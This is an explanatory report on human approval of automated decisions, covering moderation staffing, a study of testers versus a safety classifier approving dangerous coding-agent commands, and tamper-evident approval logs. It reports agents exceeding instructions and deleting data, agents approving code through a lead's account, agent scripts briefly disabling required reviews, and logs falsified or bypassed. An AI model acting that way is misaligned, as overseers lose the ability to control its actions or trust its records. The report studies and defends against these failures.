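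But appeals corrected only a small part of the damage. Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, even though the removals had become less reliable. One reason may be that YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos it removed without human review, so uploaders had less reason to appeal. These figures don't show how many of the other 11 million videos broke no rules. Half is probably too high an estimate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

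YouTube lost reviewers and lowered its standard of accuracy at the same time, and the pandemic presumably changed what people uploaded, so the effect of losing reviewers is hard to separate from the rest. Moderation software has improved greatly since 2020, so YouTube's error rates then are a poor guide to what would happen now. The low rate of appeals is probably a more lasting problem, since better software does not make users more likely to appeal its mistakes.

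### From reviewers to language models

YouTube began bringing reviewers back later in 2020. Meta and TikTok are now cutting theirs by choice. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said its "Community Standards aren't changing as a part of this shift". There is no reason to doubt this, but unchanged standards don't guarantee that a person will apply them.

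Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. That headline probably overstates the plan. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a goal of giving AI more than 90% of the review *workload* for specific content formats by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta was rerouting requests for human review to large language models. A post that fell between the two thresholds could then be sent for review as before and never reach a person.

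Meta has some evidence that its new systems work better than human reviewers. In March it wrote that, in early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By November it was reporting a smaller advantage across its tests, with the systems making on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations, according to a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

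Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favorable account, in which the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and users found it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Both accounts could be true, because results can improve on average and still be much worse in some languages. The staff cuts would be a problem under either reading of Article 20(6), because even Griffin and Stallman's proposal depends on experts who have time to study samples and correct the software.

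Meta promises that people will "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. That resembles Griffin and Stallman's exception for people who lose their accounts. Meta does not mention appeals about single posts, which are presumably far more common. If Article 20(6) requires a person for every complaint, Meta will also need people for those appeals in the EU.

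TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that the company was moving to "AI-first moderation" and that dismissed workers were fighting back. In August, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described layoffs affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The platforms were also moving some of the work elsewhere, so AI is not replacing everyone who lost a job. But moderators may spend their days looking at violence and abuse, which is a good reason to want software to do more of the work.

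### What the Commission has found about appeals

In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process breached the DSA. Users in the EU could not add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Irish media regulator had passed on dozens of complaints, and heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reported that Commission officials had hundreds. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its appeals tools to comply.

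Letting users explain their appeals matters even if a person reviews every one. If the wholesaler cannot write "this is a cupboard", the reviewer has only the photograph that the classifier got wrong. But the finding was about what users could submit, not whether a person or software decided the appeal.

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, fining X €120 million for three breaches of transparency duties, including a misleading "blue checkmark" and an inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The decision did not concern appeals, so the Commission did not have to decide whether Article 20(6) requires a person for every complaint.

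## Is a human approver worth locking in?

Making it harder to change a setting that removes the human approver is worthwhile only if the approver does something useful. If the wholesaler's clerk approves whatever appears on her screen, requiring her approval doesn't stop any false invoices. It could even do harm by preventing the wholesaler from replacing her with software that catches more of them.

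The best evidence for this objection comes from the experiment with paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

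Testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
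| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had let a command run only when both the person and the classifier approved it, on these figures it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the classifier alone. The company would be paying people to read every prompt to stop one more dangerous command in about 175. The gain may be even smaller, because people may read a command less carefully when they know that software has already checked it.

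Testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue does not explain the whole result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, and breaks and shorter shifts would not have fixed that.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

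The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. A developer whose customers' records were at risk would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and it is hard to say how far the two effects cancel out.

Anthropic also sells the product and gains when customers leave agents running for longer, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment. A favorable choice of commands could have made the classifier look better than it is, but it would not easily explain why people approved 86% of them.

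Independent evidence supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so care with code did not reliably extend to commands. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

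Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Developers also choose their own modes, and those working on live systems may prefer manual approval, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. Some of the harmful commands in the manually approved sessions may never have reached a person, since a broad allow-rule lets commands run without a prompt.

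The experiment's most important limitation for oversight commitments is that it tested one kind of decision, in which each tester saw a single dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, perhaps because a plan gives them more to disagree with. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on people to read routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about a finance director who approves two new suppliers a month. People may pay more attention to rare decisions, but this isn't guaranteed. The Citigroup trader who overrode a list of 711 warnings then approved a short summary that showed the correct total.

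### What the classifier misses

The classifier blocks 89% of clearly dangerous commands and allows the other one in nine. Anthropic had published other tests of it earlier in the year, and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked it with invented examples. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
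|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in the testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before Anthropic's improvements | not published | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after them | not published | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most realistic but also the least precise. It represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

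Anthropic collected those 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. So people had stopped some of them, perhaps including a few the classifier would have allowed. The collection also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, so it cannot show whether an attentive engineer does better than the classifier.

Some harm is invisible to both. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make`, a standard way to delete a program's temporary files and rebuild it. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. The approver sees the same text whether the command will remove the temporary files or the source code and its history.

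The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool. They tried six existing safety systems, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, and at least 35% of the tasks ended in harm with each. Their own system runs each command in an isolated container, shows a model what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. With this system, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe.

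A person who reads only the command is no better placed to judge it than a classifier that reads the same text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide (a few involved both). For commands like these, showing the approver the effects may help more than debating whether the approver should be human.

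### Why attention fails

People were poor at supervising machines long before coding agents existed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

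According to Green, training and explanations are common remedies for automation bias, but training only reduces it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. People who overrule software don't necessarily make better decisions either. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and Green finds that their overrides typically make outcomes worse.

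Overload is a more recent problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, while the user also has her own work to do. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising automation wears away the skills it requires. A clerk who has not matched an invoice to an order by hand for three years may no longer know what a suspicious one looks like. Locking the setting does nothing to preserve her skill.

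Whether asking approvers less often helps depends on which questions remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who grew more likely to say yes with each prompt. When the software asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks still succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The fatigue in this model is an assumption, so the exact figures matter less than the lesson that a shorter list of prompts can leave out the important ones.

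Even a weak reviewer can be useful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, the error rate was still high but much lower, at 44%, though the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with. A human approver is most useful when the software is bad, as Michigan's was. Anthropic's classifier is good enough that a tired tester adds almost nothing.

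### Reasons that do not depend on catching mistakes

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. Several have little to do with accuracy, such as taking responsibility, giving reasons, showing respect for the people a decision affects, or slowing the process down. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which role they intend, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person is fulfilling it.

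Responsibility is probably the most popular of these reasons. If the clerk approves the £4,180 payment, somebody can ask her why. But holding her responsible is only fair if she had the time, information and authority to refuse. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Steering control passed between stations unnoticed, the ship collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other ships. Green argues more generally that human oversight lets institutions and their suppliers shift blame to the people with the least power over the design. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating people for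 failures they could not have prevented.

Responsibility does not require an approval gate. The wholesaler's finance director could take responsibility for the whole payment system, including its error rate, without looking at any invoices. The blame would then fall on someone who, unlike the clerk, can change the system. This would still leave a problem in war, where many people think somebody should answer for a particular death as well as for a policy.

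Legitimacy is a better argument for having a person take part in each decision, at least when the decision is about someone. A user who loses her account, or a prisoner refused parole, may reasonably want to put her case to a person who can understand it and change the result. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they also note that a human's involvement can make a decision seem legitimate even when she does not understand it or cannot change it. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" 40,000 times a week is not hearing anyone's case. The argument also hardly applies to shell commands, since deleting a temporary file, for example, is not a decision about a person.

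The most practical remaining reason to lock in a human approver is that a person may not share the machine's faults. In auto mode, one language model checks another from the same company. The classifier never sees the agent's explanations, but the two models could still miss the same problems.

Anthropic's experiment only modestly supports this argument. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but about 5% of those it allowed. So they did worst where the company most needed them, perhaps because the commands the classifier allowed also looked harmless to people. The experiment did not test what would happen if an attacker could fool the classifier every time.

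In that situation even a 5% detection rate would be useful if many people were looking. Suppose a flaw lets the same destructive command past the classifier at fifty companies, and each has a person with a 5% chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and that person can warn the others. The first few companies may still lose their data. Sending a sample of commands to alert reviewers would probably give the same warning with much less work. The argument also doesn't apply when the first mistake is a missile launch.

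### A gate, a level of attention or a result

An organization can make three kinds of oversight commitment, and most existing ones are the least useful kind, which only requires a person's approval. The wholesaler's commitment that "a member of the finance team approves every payment" is an example. The wholesaler keeps it even if the clerk approves 900 invoices without reading them, but would break it by handing approvals to better software.

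The company could instead promise a level of attention. The clerk might see the invoice, the order and any change of bank account side by side, and review no more than thirty payments a day. It could also plant false invoices, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and promise that reviewers will catch at least 80% of them. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Even so, planted errors would at least make the clerk check the payments.

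The wholesaler could promise a result, such as sending fewer than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and leave open whether a clerk, a classifier or both do the checking. This resembles Green's proposal that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. But rare failures are hard to measure. To be 95% confident of that rate, the wholesaler would need about 30,000 payments in a row without a mistake, which would take nearly three years at 900 a month. An army can't and shouldn't collect evidence about wrongful strikes in this way.

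For frequent decisions whose errors somebody can count, such as most shell commands and small payments, the commitment should specify a result. On Anthropic's figures, locking in a human approver for these decisions would have meant keeping a check that catches 14% and excluding one that catches 89%. For rare decisions that nobody can undo, or that a person is entitled to have explained, the commitment should specify both a gate and a level of attention, because a gate alone is easy to satisfy. These include decisions to use lethal force, appeals against losing an account, and the release of a trade that a hard block has stopped.

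The weakness of a promise about results is that the company wanting to save the clerk's salary would also decide whether the software had outperformed her. Before removing her, it should therefore have to test both on the same planted cases, chosen by somebody else. The wholesaler's policy might then read: "Our checks catch at least 95% of planted false invoices. Before we pay a new bank account, a member of the finance team telephones the supplier." The clerk would make perhaps ten calls a month, each giving her information that was not on her screen.

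## How can a record of human approval be made tamper-evident?

An ordinary log of approvals is weak evidence because the company that promised the approvals can usually edit it. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's bank asks for proof that a member of the finance team approved every payment in June. The wholesaler exports 900 rows from its own database, each with the clerk's name and a time. An administrator could have typed all of them that morning. The recording device that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons would have the same weakness, because the army that made the promise would also own the device.

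Most methods of making a record tamper-evident are decades old and inexpensive. They are good at exposing a changed entry, but much less help with a payment that nobody logged or an approval given without thought.

### Three approvals in a chain

A hash is a short code computed from a file or a log entry. The same entry always gives the same code, and a change to any part of it gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a code of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code.

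In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. A toy version that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in pounds, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

The clerk approves payments of £4,180, £950 and £2,300. The first code is 180. For the second, 180 × 7 is 1,260, and adding 950 makes 2,210, so the code is 210. The third code is 770. Suppose the agent actually paid £9,500 on the second invoice, and an administrator edits the log so that the clerk seems to have approved that amount.

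| Entry | Amount approved | Code in the log | Amount after the edit | Code it should now have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,180 | 180 | £4,180 | 180 |
| 2 | £950 | 210 | £9,500 | 760 |
| 3 | £2,300 | 770 | £2,300 | 620 |

Anyone who recalculates the second code gets 760, but the log still has 210. If the administrator replaces the 210 with 760, the third entry stops matching, because 760 leads to 620 and the log has 770. Changing one entry therefore means changing the code of every later one. (A real hash covers the whole entry, including the name and the time. It is also much harder to cheat than the toy, in which changing £950 to £1,950 would leave the code at 210.)

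But the administrator can change every later code too. Once 620 replaces 770, the log is consistent again. A computer could rebuild a chain of 900 entries in well under a second. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much tampering a chain reveals by itself. They altered or deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000, and the chain revealed the change at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. When they wrote a second, internally consistent history, the chain alone revealed nothing.

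Digital signatures make forgery harder. The clerk holds a secret key, perhaps on a card, and her software uses it to compute a code, called a signature, from each entry she approves. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the administrator changes £950 to £9,500, the signature no longer matches the entry, and only the clerk's key can make a new one. If the company's server does the signing instead, the signature proves only that the server produced the entry.

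Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signed records for coding agents in *Agentic process evidence*, but they concede that the administrator can still delete an entry together with its signature.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The wholesaler can make a rebuilt chain detectable by sending the bank its latest hash every evening, which is called anchoring. If the bank holds 770 and the log now gives 620 for the same entry, somebody has changed the log. The bank learns nothing about the payments from the hash, and a year of SHA-256 hashes takes up about 23,000 characters.

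The administrator can still rewrite any entries made since the previous evening. Anchoring more often shortens that window, but it can cost money if the hashes go on a public blockchain, a record that many independent computers share so that no single one can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network to measure the computation each anchor takes, and estimated the fees for a log of 100,000 events, one per second.

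| Events between anchors | Time open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At those prices the wholesaler could anchor its log daily on the cheaper network for less than ten cents a month, but it has little need to, because it can email the hashes to the bank. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is justified only when the parties to a possible dispute have not agreed in advance on somebody to trust. If they have agreed, they can use a timestamping service, which signs the hash along with the time. A blockchain will seldom be necessary, because companies usually make oversight commitments to someone in particular, such as a customer or a regulator, who can keep the hashes.

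*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that an anchor shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not when somebody wrote it. If the agent pays an invoice at noon without approval, an administrator could add the approval at five o'clock, and the evening's hash would cover it like any other. To rule that out, the wholesaler could send the bank the hash of each approval with the payment instruction, so that the bank would have it before the money moved.

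### Checking one approval out of thousands

Suppose the bank wants to check only the £4,180 approval, and the wholesaler prefers not to reveal whom else it pays. With a simple chain, the bank would have to work through every later entry until it reached a hash it already held.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each approval, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The wholesaler gives the root to the bank. To check the third of eight approvals, the bank needs three other hashes: those for the fourth approval, the first pair, and the last four approvals together. From these and the third approval, it can compute the root and compare the result with the one it holds. Checking one approval in a month of 900 would take ten hashes, and checking one in a million would take twenty. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*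 (Beshane, 2026) reports that checking one entry among 100,000 took about four millionths of a second.

Public append-only logs use the same structure. The best known, Certificate Transparency, lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can request proof that such a log contains a particular entry, and proof that today's version only adds entries to yesterday's.

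The operator of a public log could cheat too, by showing one history to the bank and another to the wholesaler's auditor. Each history would pass every test on its own, so the bank and the auditor would discover the fraud only if they compared roots or relied on a common witness. Beshane acknowledges this limit in the prototype.

Publishing hashes can also leak information. Someone who suspects that the wholesaler paid a certain supplier a round sum can hash a few thousand guesses and look for a match. The usual precaution is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

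### What an approval record should contain

A tamper-evident log is of little use if its entries contain only the word "approved". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes a record's integrity from whether it contains the information needed to answer the question in dispute. A dispute over the £4,180 payment is likely to raise five issues.

| What to record | At the wholesaler | Dispute it could settle |
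|---|---|---|
| Who approved | The clerk, through a login or key that only she can use | Whether a colleague clicked in her place |
| What she saw | The invoice, the order and any warnings, as displayed | Whether the software hid a changed account number |
| Which action | The payee, account number and amount | Whether someone attached her approval to another payment |
| Which policy | The version in force, identified by its hash | Whether the payment was exempt that day |
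| When | The time of her decision and of the payment | Whether she approved before the money left |

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the approver's authority and any changes she made. Leaving these out can change the meaning of an approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) analyses twelve weeks of code changes at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead. An engineer there approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a misleading figure. GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went ahead without the fix.

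An approval also has to identify the exact action. In October an agent at Bashi AI merged seven related changes in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next change in the stack, so six of the approvals were for outdated versions by the time the agent merged those changes. Including a hash of the approved version in each record makes such mismatches easy to find.

Refusals belong in the log as well. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) would require recording rejected approvals and policy exceptions. A log of approvals alone would not show that an agent had requested approval for the same payment three times until somebody said yes.

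The software should also finish writing the record before it acts, or a crash could leave a payment with no approval on file. In Beshane's tests, waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The longer delay would matter in a system that makes thousands of automatic decisions a second, but a clerk who spends three minutes on an invoice would not notice it.

Finally, the log has to record changes to the oversight setting, with the old and new values, the time, the reason, and who or what made the change. On 29 September 2026 a script at Bashi AI lowered the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change into the main version of the code, and restored the rule ten seconds later. An auditor who checked the setting that morning and evening would have found it switched on both times. On the company's plan, GitHub displayed only the current settings, so Manji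 had to reconstruct the history from the team's notes and saved transcripts of agents' sessions. Agents had made every change to the rule that appeared in those transcripts.

### Proposals from 2026

Approval records do not show why some actions never needed approval. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes also recording the decision to exempt them, in a file called a mandate that a responsible person signs digitally. The mandate names an agent, lists the tools it may use and any limits on them, and puts each use in one of three classes: `auto` (runs without review), `confirm` (waits for a person) or `forbid` (is refused).

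The wholesaler's finance director might sign a mandate that lets payments under £1,000 run automatically and sends the rest to the clerk. If an auditor later asked why nobody had looked at a payment of £836, the wholesaler could produce the signed mandate. The director would have to sign a new mandate to move larger payments from `confirm` to `auto`, so there would be a record of that change too.

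A mandate can also limit an agent's total spending, so an agent that split the £4,180 invoice into small, exempt payments would still reach the limit. Mandato refuses any tool that the mandate does not list, whereas LangChain's gate lets an unlisted tool run. If a person later approves a refused action, Mandato adds a new entry without changing the old one.

Mandato would enforce all this through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The proxy would keep a hash-chained log and get timestamps for it from an outside service. Racioppi says the system is still under construction, and gives a plan for measuring it but no results.

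Brömme proposes anchoring approvals, tool calls and messages between agents on a blockchain, but this too is only a design. The company would send out only hashes. High-impact events such as approvals and policy exceptions might get their own anchors, while routine messages would go in batches. Brömme warns that a compromised logger could swap a real event for a harmless one before hashing it, in which case the blockchain would preserve the false version.

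The Agent Flight Recorder, by contrast, has been built. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that it typically added about 48 millionths of a second to each event. With anchoring, it exposed every alteration they tried, including the rewritten histories that the chain alone had failed to detect. Most of the events were simulated. The researchers also replayed five real coding sessions, but these contained no approvals, so they did not test how the system records a real person's decision.

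Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose attaching a signed statement to each saved change to a program. The statement would list the hashes of the agent sessions that contributed to the change, the models and tools involved, the person accountable, and any human reviewers. A check before release would block any change without a statement. This rule is sensible because it gives developers a reason to keep the records. But the reviewer field is optional and contains a login or an email address, and the signature does not prove that this person reviewed anything. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report on them in operation.

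### Payments that never reach the log

The most serious weakness of all these methods is that they protect only the entries somebody made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography cannot fix this. For example, the wholesaler's agent might make 900 payments in June, all approved, or it might make 901, with its software leaving the one unapproved payment out of the log. The logs, hashes, signatures and anchors would be identical in both cases, so no test of the log alone can show that the clerk approved every payment.

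Disproving the claim is easier, because one payment without an approval is enough if the record of approvals is complete for the period. If part of that record was lost, perhaps when the company moved to a new server, Zhao would call the payment undecidable, since the lost part may have included its approval.

A hash chain can miss omissions and insertions made while a log is being written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log, then made the agent's software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. A second log, which the researchers kept outside the agent's software, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

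Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, failed to record some of the model's proposed actions in 19 of the 28 runs examined, because it discarded incorrectly formatted replies without logging them. None of the 16 agent frameworks in the study kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. When Dai and colleagues asked volunteers to judge logs that had been altered in one place, at least two of the three readers spotted the alteration in only 37% of cases. Mechanically comparing each log with the outside log worked far better. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

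The outside log works because the agent's software has to go through it to reach the model or the computer's operating system. The wholesaler already has a similar log, because every bank transfer goes through the bank, which keeps its own list of payments. An auditor can compare that list with the approvals and find any transfer that nobody approved. The bank's list is probably better evidence than anything the wholesaler could build for itself, and it costs almost nothing to use. It would miss a card payment made through another provider.

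A point that every action must pass is harder to find when an agent has many tools. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that checks and logs an agent's actions, and tested it with two agent systems. When those systems' own tools for commands, files and web access were left on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. Mandato would address this by making the tools accept connections only from its proxy.

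*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging agents at five points, including every tool call and every message between agents. Nobody has yet reported building this design. Each entry would get the next number in a sequence, so if entry 43 disappeared, the jump from 42 to 44 would show that it was missing. Numbering cannot reveal an action that bypassed the logging point, because that action never got a number. Before the system starts, the operator would also publish a signed list of what it will and will not log. An investigator could then tell whether a record had gone missing or the operator had never promised to keep it.

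### Approvals through somebody else's account

A complete and unaltered log can still record the wrong approver. From 3 October, Bashi AI required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main version of its code. All 263 changes merged over the next two weeks, excluding routine updates by a bot, had such an approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted from the technical lead's account.

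GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Some relayed a decision Manji had made, and others were decisions Manji had left to the agent. Manji kept no note of which was which, so nobody can now find out. The log therefore cannot prove that a person considered any of the 71 changes.

Hashing and anchoring those approvals would only have preserved the ambiguity, and a digital signature would not have resolved it if the agent could use the lead's key. Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own accounts, count only approvals from a list of people, and keep those people's credentials away from agents. Bashi AI had not yet done this three days after the study ended.

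The same problem arises when an agent's own software records a person's click. In an example of Zhao's, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of the confirmation. The agent's software wrote the only evidence, so the auditor must again trust the system under investigation.

### A true record of a careless approval

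Even if the log is complete and every entry is genuine, the clerk may have used her own key to click "approve" without reading the invoice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that the share of code changes on which a person had written a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The log entry for an approval without comment is the same whether the person read carefully for an hour or didn't read at all.

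A log can at least collect clues about whether reviewers examined what they approved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time available to them, and having them write down their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. The written judgement is probably the better clue, because a clerk checking an invoice has to commit to an answer that somebody can later compare with the invoice. Time is easier to fake, because the clerk can open the invoice, wait without reading it, and then click "approve".

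## How could an outsider verify that a person made the decision?

Inspectors could ask an army to prove any of three claims about its armed drones: that they cannot attack without a person's approval, that they are currently set to wait for that approval, or that a person ordered a particular attack. Proving one of these claims does little to prove the others. For example, a drone that can attack alone may still have waited for an order every time, and one that is set to wait today may have attacked alone last week. The furniture wholesaler's bank could ask for the same kinds of proof about payments.

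### Why inspectors cannot rule out an autonomous mode

A software setting can determine whether a person makes the decision, so inspectors would have to examine a drone's code, which Gubrud and Altmann expected states to refuse. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that an army could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. Even a thorough inspection would therefore prove little about which software the drone ran the next day.

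Inspectors can check hardware more reliably than software, which an army can change by uploading a new version. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed drones would be best for verification, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up soon. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a narrower search, in which inspectors check whether a weapon contains AI chips and what those chips control. CSET also discusses anti-tamper techniques for keeping the inspected code unchanged.

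Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot attack by itself. This seems to overstate the evidence, because an ordinary processor can run simple recognition software, and Kallenborn also notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire on their own.

The wholesaler's bank is better placed than an arms inspector to verify that a person made the decision, because the bank controls the system that sends the money. If the bank has never issued the agent a login that can send payments, it does not need to read the agent's code. However, the wholesaler could still lend the agent the clerk's login.

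### How the glass box would work

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking individual attacks after they happen, with a recording device they called a glass box. (It is "glass" and not "black" because its hardware and software would be public.) The scheme has six steps:

1. The army registers every remotely operated weapon with a treaty organisation. It installs one glass box at the operator's console and another on the weapon.
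2. When the operator selects a target and orders an attack, the army records what was on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes for the operator and the commander, which might be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
3. The army keeps this record. The console's glass box stores only the record's hash and the time of the order.
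4. The weapon's glass box detects the shot and stores the time, with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console sends its hash and time over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores those too.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the codes.
6. If somebody later questions an attack, the inspectors ask the army for the record, compute its hash and compare it with the one they hold.

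The army can't rewrite the record after an inspection, because the hash would no longer match. It could refuse to hand the record over, but a treaty can treat refusal as a violation in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear inspectors already presume the worst when a state will not cooperate.

The times matter as much as the hashes. Suppose inspectors question two attacks by the same drone.

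| Event | Stored in | Morning attack | Afternoon attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator orders the attack | Console's box | 09:03:12.4 | 16:20:45.0 |
| The drone fires a missile | Drone's box | 09:03:13.1 | 16:20:43.8 |
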